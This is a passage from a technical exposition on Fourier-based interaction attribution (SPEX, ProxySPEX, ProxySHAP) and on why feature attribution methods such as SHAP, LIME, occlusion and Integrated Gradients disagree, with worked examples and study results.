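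For example, F({1}) = (3/4 − 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = −1/16. Adding all four coefficients gives 3/4, the output when nothing is known. Reversing the signs of the coefficients for {1} and {1, 2} before adding gives 1, the output when only the first input is known.

Each coefficient determines a Banzhaf interaction index, (−2)^|S| · F(S), which is 4 · (−1/16) = −1/4 for this pair. The interaction contribution of S is

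I(S) = (−2)^|S| · Σ F(T), over all T that contain S

so the first input contributes −2 · (−1/16 − 1/16) = 1/4, as before. Kang and colleagues give similar conversions for the other indices. A user can therefore search in the Fourier basis and report the results in any other form.

The detour through the Fourier basis is taken because of noise. If an error raises the measured output for the empty coalition, v(∅), by 0.04, both single contributions in the AND basis shift by −0.04 and the pair's shifts by +0.04. In the Fourier basis, each coefficient shifts by only 0.01. With n features, an error in v(∅) changes every interaction contribution by the full size of the error, but every Fourier coefficient by only 1/2ⁿ of it.

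The Fourier basis is orthogonal, so the squared errors in all the coefficients add up to the mean squared error in the outputs. In the AND basis, a contribution from five features is a sum of 32 outputs with alternating signs. If the errors in those outputs are independent and have equal variance, the error in the contribution has 32 times that variance.

An algorithm for finding sparse interactions in the AND basis already existed. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* recommends it because it scales only as nK log n, where K is the number of important interactions. Kang and colleagues, several of whom had developed that algorithm, report that it fails in practice because the AND basis amplifies noise.

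### How SPEX finds the large coefficients

SPEX (short for Spectral Explainer) chooses coalitions so that the outputs reveal which groups have large coefficients. It has three stages.

First, it sorts the groups into bins. It draws eight random sets of features and forms 256 coalitions, one for each way of choosing among the eight sets. A feature is known in a coalition if it belongs to an odd number of the chosen sets. A Fourier transform of the 256 outputs gives 256 sums, each adding up the coefficients of all the groups in one bin. Two groups share a bin if, for each of the eight sets, they both have an odd number of members in it or both have an even number. If 80 coefficients are large, about three quarters of them will be the only large one in their bin.

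Second, SPEX works out which group produced each large sum. It flips some of the features in all 256 coalitions, hiding the known ones and revealing the hidden ones, and runs the model again. A group's coefficient changes sign if the flip affected an odd number of its members. SPEX takes the sets of features to flip from an error-correcting code, which engineers designed to recover messages from noisy channels. For 1,000 features, this takes 55 rounds. Flipping one feature at a time would also identify the group, but would take 1,000 rounds. In its basic form, the code can identify a group if the number of its members plus the number of signs reversed by noise is at most five.

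Third, SPEX subtracts the coefficients it has found. It runs the first two stages with three independent draws of random sets, so two groups that share a bin in one draw usually have separate bins in another. Subtracting a known coefficient from its bin in each draw can leave another coefficient alone in a bin, and SPEX repeats the process until it finds no new coefficients.

The total for 1,000 features is 3 draws × 256 coalitions × 56 rounds (the original and 55 flips), or 43,008 model calls. Doubling the number of features adds only a few thousand calls. With 16 coalitions per draw instead of 256, the total falls to 2,688, but there are fewer bins to separate the groups.

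### Tests on language models

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three tasks. In the first, DistilBERT classified 160 film reviews as positive or negative, and the features were words. In the other two, a small Llama model answered 100 questions each from DROP, which requires counting or arithmetic over a passage, and HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several articles. The features were words for DROP and sentences for HotpotQA. For these tasks, v measured how probable the model's original answer was after some of the text was hidden.

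Kang and colleagues measured success by *faithfulness*, the share of the variance in the model's outputs that an explanation predicts on new random coalitions. They used 10,000 test coalitions per input, with each feature hidden half the time. In the table, the single-feature column gives the better of the LIME and Banzhaf results. The last column gives the best result from an index that scores every pair or triple, where one was feasible.

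| Input | Model calls for SPEX | SPEX | Single features | All pairs or triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 22,000–28,000 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | about 43,000 | 0.71 | 0.59 | – |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 22,000–28,000 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 39,000–43,000 | 0.55 | 0.48 | – |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 22,000 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
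| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 28,000–31,000 | 0.63 | 0.53 | – |

SPEX was more faithful than the single-feature methods in every row. With few features, scoring every group worked about as well as SPEX, and better on the shorter HotpotQA inputs. SPEX's main advantage is that it still runs when there are too many groups to list. It also needed few terms, using an average of 82 coefficients for the longest reviews, far fewer than the number of words.

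SHAP scores had negative values on this measure for most input lengths, which means they predicted the outputs worse than a constant would. But the test is a poor way to judge their quality as Shapley values, because Shapley values have to add up to the prediction for the full input, while the test uses inputs with about half the features hidden. Banzhaf values give the best additive fit to such inputs, so they are the fairer comparison.

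Annotators have marked the sentences needed to answer each HotpotQA question, so interactions can also be checked against human judgement. SPEX's ten strongest interactions matched the marked sentences better than the ten strongest from third-order Faith-Shap or Faith-Banzhaf did. In one input of 128 sentences, SPEX's strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three marked sentences.

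### A puzzle that a language model gets wrong

Kang and colleagues used SPEX to investigate a mistake by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The prompt was a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from five people on the track. The reader is near a lever that can switch the trolley's direction, and pulling it may cause physical strain because the reader hasn't stretched. The model had to say whether the statement "You should not pull the lever" is true. It is, since nobody is in danger, but the model answered "false" 92.1% of the time.

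The value function was the log-probability of "true" minus that of "false". According to the SHAP scores, the two occurrences of "trolley" lowered it most, and the last sentence, about stretching, seemed to raise it. SPEX found a negative interaction, which the SHAP scores did not show, among four words: both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". Together these words describe the original puzzle, in which pulling the lever saves five people. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may be overfitted to that puzzle.

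This reading is plausible, but Kang and colleagues did not test it by rewording the prompt. They had stronger evidence for Llama 3.2 3B, which answered the same question correctly only 11.8% of the time. For that model, SHAP gave its most negative scores to words such as "pulling" and "lever" and positive scores to the words around them. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the last sentence and found a strong interaction among "you", "haven't" and "yet". This suggested that the last sentence was lowering accuracy, although it gives an extra reason not to pull the lever. When the researchers deleted that sentence, accuracy rose to 20.8%.

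They also explained an image model's description of a photograph, "A dog playing with a basketball." They divided the photograph into 48 patches and blurred some at a time. SHAP highlighted the dog and the ball separately. SPEX found positive interactions between patches of the dog and patches of the ball, so the two together made the description more probable than their separate effects would suggest. Interactions between different parts of the dog were negative, because one part was often enough to recognise it.

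### Fitting trees to the model's outputs

Tens of thousands of model calls are too many for a large language model. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number by using another regularity. When a group has a large Fourier coefficient, its subsets often have large coefficients too. They measured this on 20 inputs each from a film-review task and an image-caption task. For each group with one of the largest coefficients, they removed one member at a time and checked whether the smaller group also had one of the largest coefficients. On average, more than 80% of the smaller groups did.

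Boosted decision trees are good at learning such hierarchies because they add splits one at a time, each within a branch that earlier splits created. ProxySPEX works in four steps:

1. Draw random coalitions and run the model on each.
2. Fit boosted trees that predict the output from which features are known.
3. Calculate the trees' Fourier coefficients and keep the largest.
4. If it improves accuracy in cross-validation, re-estimate those coefficients by regression on the original outputs.

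The third step works upwards from the leaves. At a split on feature i, let L be the coefficient of a group in the branch where i is hidden, and R its coefficient in the branch where i is known. In the combined tree, the group's coefficient is (L + R)/2, and the coefficient of the group with i added is (L − R)/2.

A tree for the OR example can split first on whether input 1 is known, returning 1 if it is. If input 1 is unknown, the tree splits on whether input 2 is known, returning 1 if it is and 3/4 if not. The lower split has coefficients of 7/8 for the empty group and −1/8 for {2}. At the upper split, {1} gets (7/8 − 1)/2 = −1/16, and {1, 2} gets (−1/8 − 0)/2 = −1/16, as in the direct calculation.

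Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with SPEX and with a lasso that gave scores only to single features:

| Data | Features | Inputs explained |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 256–512 words | 20 |
| DROP | 256–512 words | 50 |
| HotpotQA | 64–128 sentences | 50 |
| Captioned photographs | 60–85 image patches and words | 50 |

All methods received between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n model calls, or between 4,096 and 16,384 for a review of 256 words. ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than the lasso on average. The lasso soon stopped improving as the number of calls grew, while ProxySPEX continued to improve. SPEX was competitive with the lasso only with many calls. On the reviews and photographs, ProxySPEX matched SPEX's faithfulness with about a tenth of the calls, and about 200 coefficients preserved nearly all of that faithfulness.

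The gain in total time was smaller, because fitting the trees also takes time. ProxySPEX was about three times faster than SPEX for DistilBERT and five times faster for the larger image-caption model. The advantage should grow when each model call takes longer.

Interactions also helped to identify which features to remove. Butler and colleagues used each explanation to choose a fixed number of features whose removal should change the output most. Removing the features chosen with ProxySPEX affected the real model more than removing those chosen with the lasso. Scoring each feature separately can easily lead to bad choices when words are redundant.

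### ProxySHAP and the limits of correction

ProxySPEX reports the interactions of the fitted trees, which may differ from those of the model. Deep trees also have so many Fourier coefficients that the method has to discard many of them. In 2026, Thies and colleagues introduced *ProxySHAP*, which addresses both problems. It computes any standard interaction index directly from the trees in polynomial time, using the leaf-by-leaf formula described earlier. On nine data sets, this was usually 2 to more than 10,000 times faster than going through the Fourier coefficients.

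ProxySHAP can then correct the trees' remaining error, as RegressionMSR does for single features, by applying SHAP-IQ's estimator to that error. The corrected scores are exact once the sample includes every coalition. ProxySHAP is faster without the correction, and most groups then have a score of exactly zero.

Thies and colleagues compared ProxySHAP with five other estimators on 54 data sets of tables, images, text, molecules and image-caption pairs, usually explaining 30 inputs from each. Where they could calculate the exact interactions, they measured the squared error relative to the squared size of the true scores. Some version of ProxySHAP generally had the lowest error, often by several orders of magnitude. KernelSHAP-IQ estimated pairwise interactions more accurately in some data sets with around 30 features when it had many model calls, which gave its regression on all pairs enough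 data.

For pairs, the correction reduced the error in data sets with up to 90 features if the sample was large enough. For triples, it made the estimates worse in data sets with more than 30 features, even with large samples. The correction adds a noisy estimate of the remaining error, and SHAP-IQ's variance grows quickly with the size of the group. When the trees already fit well, the added noise can exceed the error that the correction is meant to remove.

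As a rule of thumb, Thies and colleagues recommend the correction for fewer than 30 features. With more features, they recommend it only if the number of sampled coalitions is much larger than n^(k−1), where n is the number of features and k is the order of the explanation. For triples among 100 features, that means far more than 10,000 coalitions.

Thies and colleagues also explained CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption, on 200 photographs with captions. Scoring the word "dog" together with an image patch can show which part of the photograph the model matched to the word, which a score for the word alone can't. Each explanation covered 60 to 72 patches and words and used between 1,000 and 100,000 model calls. Exact scores were not available for comparison, so they tested the explanations by adding and removing features in order of importance and measuring how quickly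 the match score changed. Uncorrected ProxySHAP gave better explanations for its running time than ProxySPEX or the regression previously used for this task. The correction took about ten times as long and didn't improve the explanations.

ProxySHAP also ran on data sets with up to 1,776 features, where 2,000 shallow trees worked much better than the default of 100 deeper ones. But for the data sets with more than 100 features, the models being explained were tree ensembles, which are the easiest models for trees to approximate, so the evidence for ProxySHAP's advantage on neural networks comes from smaller inputs.

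### Where sparsity may fail

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail if v is not sparse. Its sparsity depends partly on the basis. A rule that requires ten conditions at once has a single interaction contribution in the AND basis, but 1,024 Fourier coefficients of equal size. SPEX has too few bins to separate that many, and its code is not designed for groups of ten.

Random sampling has trouble with such a rule in any basis. If each feature is hidden half the time, all ten are known in only one coalition in 1,024, or about 40 out of 40,000. An explanation could miss the rule and still have high faithfulness, because the rule hardly affects the outputs on random coalitions, even though it may decide the prediction for the full input, where all ten conditions hold. Faithfulness on half-hidden inputs is therefore weaker evidence about the prediction being explained than it appears.

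The hierarchy that ProxySPEX relies on can also fail to hold. Butler and colleagues built an artificial function from ten random groups of five features each, with no effects from smaller groups. The function was very sparse, but boosted trees learned it poorly because no single split gives any information about which other features belong to the group.

The tests on language models also don't rule out many small interactions. On the longest film reviews, SPEX's 82 coefficients left 29% of the variance unexplained, and on DROP, SPEX left between a third and a half unexplained. The missing part could consist of thousands of weak interactions or a few large groups that the search could not identify. We can't tell which from the number of coefficients SPEX finds, because the search is designed to return a short list. But a user can measure each explanation's faithfulness on new coalitions, including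 some with only a few features hidden. If faithfulness is low, the listed interactions may be real, but they don't fully explain how the model used the input.

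## How and why attribution methods disagree on the same model

Two programs can explain the same prediction of the same model, make no error, and still rank the features in opposite orders. More samples don't help if the programs measure different things. Besides Shapley scores, data scientists commonly use these methods, which also give one number per feature:

- *Occlusion* resets one feature to its baseline value and records how far the output falls. EXPLAIN makes the same comparison with an average over replacement values.
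- The *gradient* is the list of derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ at the instance. Each derivative gives the change in the output per unit of change in one feature, for very small changes. A variant called *SmoothGrad* averages the gradient over many copies of the instance with random noise added.
- *Gradient times input* multiplies each derivative by the feature's value. The result estimates the effect of resetting the feature to zero, assuming that the slope stays the same all the way.
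- *Integrated Gradients*, the method behind Integrated Hessians, adds up each feature's effect along a straight line from the baseline to the instance.
- *LIME*, from which KernelSHAP developed, fits a linear formula to the model's outputs on altered copies of the instance. Closer copies count for more, and the coefficients are the scores.

A plain gradient measures only how the output changes close to the instance, while Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the instance. Suppose a model returns x up to a limit of 1, the baseline is x = 0, and the instance is x = 2. The gradient at the instance is zero, although the output is 1 higher than at the baseline. Along the path, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average slope is 1/2. Integrated Gradients multiplies this average by the distance of 2, which gives the full increase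 of 1.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* identifies Integrated Gradients with the Aumann–Shapley value, a close relative of the Shapley value used for sharing costs that vary continuously. With a fixed baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value give the same scores for a product of different features, such as x₁x₂. But for x₁²x₂ at (1, 1), the Shapley value gives 1/2 to each feature, while Integrated Gradients gives 2/3 to x₁ and 1/3 to x₂.

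### One model, several rankings

The model f = x₁x₂ + 1.2x₃ outputs 2 + 1.2 = 3.2 at the instance (2, 1, 1) and 0 at the baseline, where every feature is zero.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each feature alone (pure effect) | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Shapley value | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Gradient | 1 | 2 | 1.2 | – |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 2 | 1.2 | 5.2 |
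| Occlusion (full effect) | 2 | 2 | 1.2 | 5.2 |

The product x₁x₂ contributes 2 to the output, but only when both features are present. Removing either one removes the full 2, so occlusion gives each feature a score of 2. The Shapley value splits the 2 equally and gives each a score of 1. The third feature has the same score under both methods, between 1 and 2, so it ranks first under the Shapley value and last under occlusion.

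Every number in the table is correct. If one of the three values might be wrong and the user wants to know which error could affect the output most, occlusion gives the right ranking. A user who wants to divide the 3.2 among the features needs the Shapley value or Integrated Gradients, because only their scores add up to that total. The gradient is the best guide to the effect of a small adjustment. Raising x₂ by 0.1 adds 0.2 to the output, compared with 0.12 for x₃ and 0.1 for x₁.

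The gradient's scores also depend on units. If x₁ is a length and the user switches from metres to centimetres, the derivative with respect to x₁ falls from 1 to 0.01, while the other scores in the table stay the same. The gradient can also differ in sign from the other methods' scores. For f = 2x at x = −1, the gradient is +2 because raising x would raise the output. The other methods give −2 because the current value of x puts the output below its baseline.

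LIME can produce either ranking of the third feature. Suppose its altered copies reset some features to zero, and that a copy's weight is multiplied by a factor r for each feature it resets. Fitting a linear formula to all eight copies gives

x₁ and x₂: 2/(1 + r) each; x₃: 1.2

With r = 1, all copies count equally and the scores match the Shapley values. As r approaches zero, the copies closest to the instance far outweigh the others and the scores approach those of occlusion. The third feature drops from first place to last when r falls below 2/3. Neither the model nor the instance determines r, so which feature ranks first depends on the value chosen by the person running LIME or on the software's default.

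Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) generalise this observation in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*. They show that eight methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and all the others defined above, each fit a simple function to the model in some neighbourhood of the instance. The methods differ only in which neighbourhood they use and how they measure the error of the fit.

### How often methods disagree in practice

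*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022; journal version 2024) is the best-known study of such conflicts. Krishna, Han and colleagues first interviewed 25 data scientists from three American companies in technology and finance. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often seen the methods disagree.

The interviews also established what data scientists regard as disagreement. Almost all of them (24 of 25) thought that the scores themselves were not comparable between methods. They looked instead at which features came top, in what order and with what signs, and at whether one particular feature ranked above another. Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures. The first four compare the k features with the largest absolute scores under each method:

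| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k features that both methods list |
| Rank agreement | Share that both list in the same position |
| Sign agreement | Share that both list with the same sign |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that both list in the same position with the same sign |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the two rankings of a chosen set of features |
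| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs from a chosen set that both methods put in the same order |

For the Shapley and occlusion scores in the example above, sign agreement over all three features is 1, the maximum, because every score is positive. But the rank correlation is −1, the minimum, and pairwise rank agreement is 1/3. A single measure can therefore be misleading.

Krishna and colleagues then applied LIME, KernelSHAP, gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad to four data sets. Two were tables. COMPAS has seven features describing criminal defendants and their predicted risk of reoffending, and German Credit describes loan applicants. The other two contained news sentences and photographs. The models were logistic regression, a random forest, boosted trees and three kinds of neural network. For the methods that rely on sampling, they used enough samples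 for the scores to settle, or many more than usually recommended, so sampling error probably explains little of the disagreement.

For the neural network on COMPAS, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for at least several defendants. Throughout the tabular experiments, the gradient agreed well with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed well with Integrated Gradients. Methods from different pairs, such as the gradient and Integrated Gradients, disagreed much more strongly. Their definitions would suggest this, since the first pair measures slopes and the second measures contributions.

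The methods disagreed more on the news sentences. Among the top 11 words, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. LIME had an average rank correlation of 0.273 with the other methods, and KernelSHAP only 0.113. For photographs, agreement depended on the features scored. LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 and a feature agreement of 0.95 when they scored the same predefined regions. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, two gradient methods that scored individual pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

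Some of these figures are hard to interpret without knowing what chance would produce. On COMPAS, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of seven features. Two random rankings would have an average feature agreement of 5/7, or 0.71, close to the 0.75 below which they call disagreement non-trivial. Rank agreement, in contrast, can understate how similar two rankings are. If two methods list the same 11 words in the same order, except that one method moves the last word to the top, every word changes position and rank agreement is 0. The researchers also tried a softer measure that gives partial credit for nearby positions. It would give this case 0.83, and it showed more agreement on COMPAS. The methods clearly disagree, but the size of the disagreement depends a lot on the measure.

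### How data scientists choose between explanations

In the last part of the study, the researchers asked 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from industry, what they would do when two explanations conflict. Twelve of the 25 had also taken part in the interviews. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations of the COMPAS network's predictions, and the researchers had chosen pairs that disagreed strongly. In 68% of their answers, participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed.

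Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient times input in only 7.0%. A third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and nearly as many (32%) concerned whether the explanation matched their intuition. Another 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. In 38% of cases, participants answered "it depends".

Fourteen participants said they had met such disagreements at work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, such as choosing the method with the best-documented software, and five had no way to decide. These 12 people are the 86% that the paper highlights. The other two used measures of how faithful an explanation is to the model.

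Twelve participants are too few to support a precise percentage, and the instructions may have encouraged them to choose by reputation. These contained about one line on each method, with a note that participants needed to know no more. The description of Integrated Gradients, for example, mentioned two axioms but no baseline. Even so, one participant gave what is probably the best answer, that the choice depends on whether the user wants a comparison with a baseline or a description of local behaviour.

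### Sources of disagreement

Methods can differ in the output they explain. Suppose two features each add 2 to a model's log-odds, starting from 0. The probability rises from 0.50 to 0.88 with either feature alone and to 0.98 with both. On the log-odds scale, each feature scores 2 under occlusion, the Shapley value and the pure effect, because the model is additive. On the probability scale, each feature scores 0.10 under occlusion, 0.24 under the Shapley value and 0.38 under the pure effect. These scores differ because the change of scale creates an interaction, and the methods treat interactions differently.

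Methods can also disagree because they use different value functions. Marginal and conditional averaging can give different scores when features are correlated, and changing a fixed baseline can also change the scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* illustrates the effect of the baseline with f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1). From a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each feature 1/2. From (1, 0), it gives (0, 1), because only the second feature has changed. The total to explain is 1 in both cases, so checking the sum would not reveal that the baselines differ.

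Even when methods use the same output and value function, their scores can differ in how much of each interaction they include, as the pure effect, the Shapley value and occlusion do in the three-feature example. For LIME and the gradient methods, scores also depend on the size of the neighbourhood around the input. A gradient describes an infinitesimal neighbourhood, while LIME's neighbourhood can include copies of the input in which most of the features have changed.

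Some methods also depend on the internal structure of the model. Layer-wise relevance propagation, for example, passes the network's output backwards through the layers according to a fixed rule, so two networks that compute the same function can get different explanations. Finally, sampling error can make two runs of the same method give different results, and it is the only one of these sources of disagreement that more computation can remove.

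### Separating interactions from dependence

Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, study two of these sources, interactions and dependence between features. They use the model

f = 3X₁X₂ + X₃ + 2X₄

where X₁ follows a standard normal distribution, and X₂ and X₃ are each −1 or 1 with equal probability. X₄ is normally distributed around X₃ with variance 1, so these two features are correlated. The model contains an interaction between X₁ and X₂ but none between X₃ and X₄. At (1, 1, 1, 1), the prediction is 6 and the average prediction is 0. Their definitions give these scores:

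| Averaging | Score | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ | X₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Pure effect | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Marginal | Shapley value | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Marginal | Full effect | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Conditional | Pure effect | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2.76 |
| Conditional | Shapley value | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.62 | 1.38 |
| Conditional | Full effect | 3 | 3 | 0.24 | 0 |

For X₁ and X₂, marginal and conditional averaging give the same results, so all the disagreement comes from the interaction. For X₃ and X₄, the three marginal rows agree, and the disagreement appears only with conditional averaging. X₄ has the highest Shapley value under marginal averaging and the lowest under conditional averaging. Conditional averaging also makes the pure and full effects of X₃ and X₄ differ, because each feature contains information about the other.

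Herbinger and colleagues prove that these patterns are general. Scores with the same removal rule differ only in how they weight interaction contributions. Under conditional averaging, these contributions can come from dependence between features alone. Marginal and conditional scores that treat interactions the same way differ only because the marginal and conditional distributions differ.

GRANITE reduces disagreement by splitting the input space into regions and explaining each prediction relative to its own region. The model is 3X₁ + X₃ + 2X₄ when X₂ = 1, so it has no interactions there. Where X₃ = 1, X₃ is constant and so cannot be correlated with X₄. In the region where X₂ and X₃ are both 1, all six rows of the table become (3, 0, 0, 0).

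The methods now agree, but their scores explain a rise of only 3 instead of 6, because the average prediction in that region is 3. The rest comes from the choice of region and is not credited to any feature. X₂ scores zero because it is constant within the region, but changing it from 1 to −1 would lower the prediction from 6 to 0. A reader therefore needs the description of the region as well as the scores.

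GRANITE finds regions in real data by building a small decision tree whose splits reduce the disagreement between two chosen scores as much as possible. Herbinger and colleagues tested it on hourly bicycle rentals, with boosted trees, a neural network and a random forest. The table gives the disagreement remaining on test data as a percentage of the disagreement without splits. Each range covers the three models' averages.

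| Scores compared | One level of splits | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure and full effects, single predictions | 26–30% | 10–12% | 3–4% |
| Marginal and conditional, single predictions | 36–37% | 15–18% | 11–16% |
| Pure and full effects, whole data set | 36–42% | 12–16% | 3–6% |
| Marginal and conditional, whole data set | 21–26% | 6–10% | 2–5% |

Three levels of splits, which produce at most eight regions, removed most of the disagreement. One useful split separated working days from other days. Rentals peaked at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days, so no single curve for the hour of the day could describe both patterns.

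Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge that GRANITE works best when effects change abruptly. If an effect varies smoothly with another feature, as in x₁x₂ with two continuous features, each split only reduces the interaction, and close agreement may require many regions. In their experiments, they reduced interactions and dependence separately, so eight regions may not be enough to make all six rows of a table like the one above agree. Their definition of disagreement covers only removal rules and interactions, so GRANITE would not reconcile LIME with a gradient.

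### Defect, different questions or useful information

Krishna and colleagues regard disagreement mainly as a danger, because practitioners may base an important decision on a misleading explanation. They found that methods disagreed about as much on neural networks as on logistic regression, or more. They suggest that complex models make it harder for any method to find the true explanation, so different methods give "differently false explanations". This may happen when approximations are poor, but disagreement is not evidence of falsehood. Rankings for the three-feature model conflict even though its formula is short and fully known and the scores are exact.

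*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that asking which of two methods is correct is usually the wrong question, because every method defines importance through choices about the value function, the reference input, the path, the distribution of altered inputs or the rule for passing credit through a network. The paper proposes a ten-item checklist for researchers to report these choices with their scores. This view fits the examples above better than Krishna and colleagues' does, but it requires the user to know which question matters for the decision. Participants in the user study mostly chose by reputation or intuition instead.

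*XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) treats disagreement as information. Its software displays TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME scores for a random forest side by side, with counts of the decision rules that involve each range of a feature's values. Users can compare any conflict with what is known about the subject. Three specialists who tried the system found it useful for identifying influential features and for avoiding too much trust in predictions, although the one without a background in explanation methods had trouble relating the rules to the scores. A trial with three people is too small to show that the display improves decisions, and users must judge agreement by eye.

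A disagreement between two methods is more informative when they differ in fewer choices. With marginal averaging or a fixed baseline, a gap between a feature's pure and full effects shows that the feature interacts with others in the model, but with conditional averaging, correlation alone can cause such a gap, as it does for X₃ and X₄. A gap between marginal and conditional scores shows that correlations matter. If TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP differ on the same output with the same background data and removal rule, the cause must be sampling error or a software fault, since both estimate the same Shapley values. A disagreement between LIME and Integrated Gradients could come from the baseline, the neighbourhood, the interactions or all of these, so the user can learn very little from it alone.

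### Averaging and training for agreement

One participant in the study by Krishna and colleagues proposed combining the conflicting explanations. Averaging several runs of the same method reduces sampling error, but averaging different methods usually produces a number with no clear meaning. In the three-feature example, averaging the Shapley value with occlusion gives (1.5, 1.5, 1.2), which adds up to 4.2 instead of 3.2. Averaging the Shapley value with the gradient adds an amount of output to a rate of change, so the result depends on the units of each feature.

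An average across methods also depends on which methods the user includes. Gradient and SmoothGrad usually agree because they measure nearly the same thing, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Including both gives slopes twice the weight in the average.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes changing the model by making agreement between explanations part of its training objective, so that developers can control the amount of disagreement during training. The paper treats explanations as signals to use alongside other checks and takes no position on how useful they are.

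Training a model so that attribution methods agree on it could be useful if the resulting model is simpler and equally accurate. Methods that compare the instance with the same baseline, for example, agree completely on a linear model. But the new explanations describe the new model and don't show which explanation of the original was right. A useless model can also produce high agreement. If it gives the same output for every input, every method gives every feature a score of zero, so developers have to check whether training for agreement has reduced accuracy.

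### When tests of faithfulness disagree

A natural way to settle a dispute is to test which explanation describes the model more accurately. Researchers have proposed many measures of this *faithfulness* besides the share of variance used to test SPEX. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine three of them:

- *Sufficiency* keeps only the features that the explanation selects and measures how far the output falls. A smaller fall is better.
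- *Comprehensiveness* deletes the selected features and measures how far the output falls. A larger fall is better.
- *Infidelity* changes the input at random and measures how badly the scores predict the resulting change in the output. A smaller error is better.

Infidelity is the average of

(φ₁I₁ + … + φₙIₙ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

where I is the random change to the input. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the three measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

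In the three-feature model, suppose each explanation selects only its top feature, which is x₃ for the Shapley value and x₁ for occlusion (tied with x₂), and that deleting a feature resets it to zero. Keeping only x₃ lowers the output from 3.2 to 1.2, while keeping only x₁ lowers it to 0, so the Shapley value scores better on sufficiency. Deleting x₃ lowers the output by 1.2, while deleting x₁ lowers it by 2, so occlusion scores better on comprehensiveness. When only one feature is selected, sufficiency depends on its pure effect and comprehensiveness on its full effect.

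Infidelity depends on which random changes the tester chooses. If each change resets one feature to zero, the occlusion scores predict every fall in the model's output exactly, while the Shapley value for x₁ predicts a fall of 1 when the true fall is 2. If every change resets all three features, the Shapley values predict the fall of 3.2 exactly, while the occlusion scores predict 5.2. These comparisons first divide each score by the feature's value, because the infidelity formula multiplies each score by the size of the change. For very small changes, the gradient has the lowest error.

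*The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* compared measures of faithfulness for local explanations of trained tabular classifiers and found that the measures disagreed. A data scientist who uses one of them to choose between two explanations may therefore still be choosing arbitrarily, because the result can depend on which measure they picked.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that calling an explanation "faithful" is incomplete without specifying what the explanation claims, which inputs to compare and how to combine the results. They argue that the setting can justify some of these choices. In the United States, for instance, a lender that refuses a loan must give the applicant the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues examined a bank's proposed procedure for selecting these reasons, which ranks fixed-length lists by their average Shapley score relative to a baseline. They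 found that the purpose and form of the notice to the applicant justified some parts of the procedure but not others.

Faithfulness tests are still useful for rejecting bad explanations. If the user needs to know how the model's output changes when one value is missing, an explanation that predicts those changes poorly is a bad one, whatever its theoretical justification. The test has to match the intended use, and the user should choose it before seeing which method scores best.

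### Disagreement between equally accurate models

Explanations can also disagree when one method explains two models that make the same prediction. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, measured this disagreement on 24 data sets, using logistic regression and four kinds of tree ensemble. The study compared explanations only for test instances that all five models put in the same class, on average 68.3% of them.

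In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons between pairs of models, the rank correlation between the two models' SHAP scores was below 0.5. The average correlation was 0.676 between two tree ensembles and 0.415 between a tree ensemble and logistic regression. In 76.8% of the comparisons, the models' top three features were not the same. For COMPAS defendants whom both models classified as high-risk, boosted trees gave the most weight to prior convictions, while logistic regression gave the most weight to age.

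Thackshanaramana argues that the type of model causes most of the difference, because logistic regression cannot represent interactions in the way that trees can. In a second experiment, the correlation was 0.369 between boosted trees and logistic regression, and 1.000 between two runs of the same boosted-tree algorithm on the same training data. The 1.000 is weak evidence for the argument because the two runs differed only in their random seed, which changes little or nothing in this algorithm under its default settings. The average of 0.676 between different tree ensembles is a better comparison, and it is far below 1.000.

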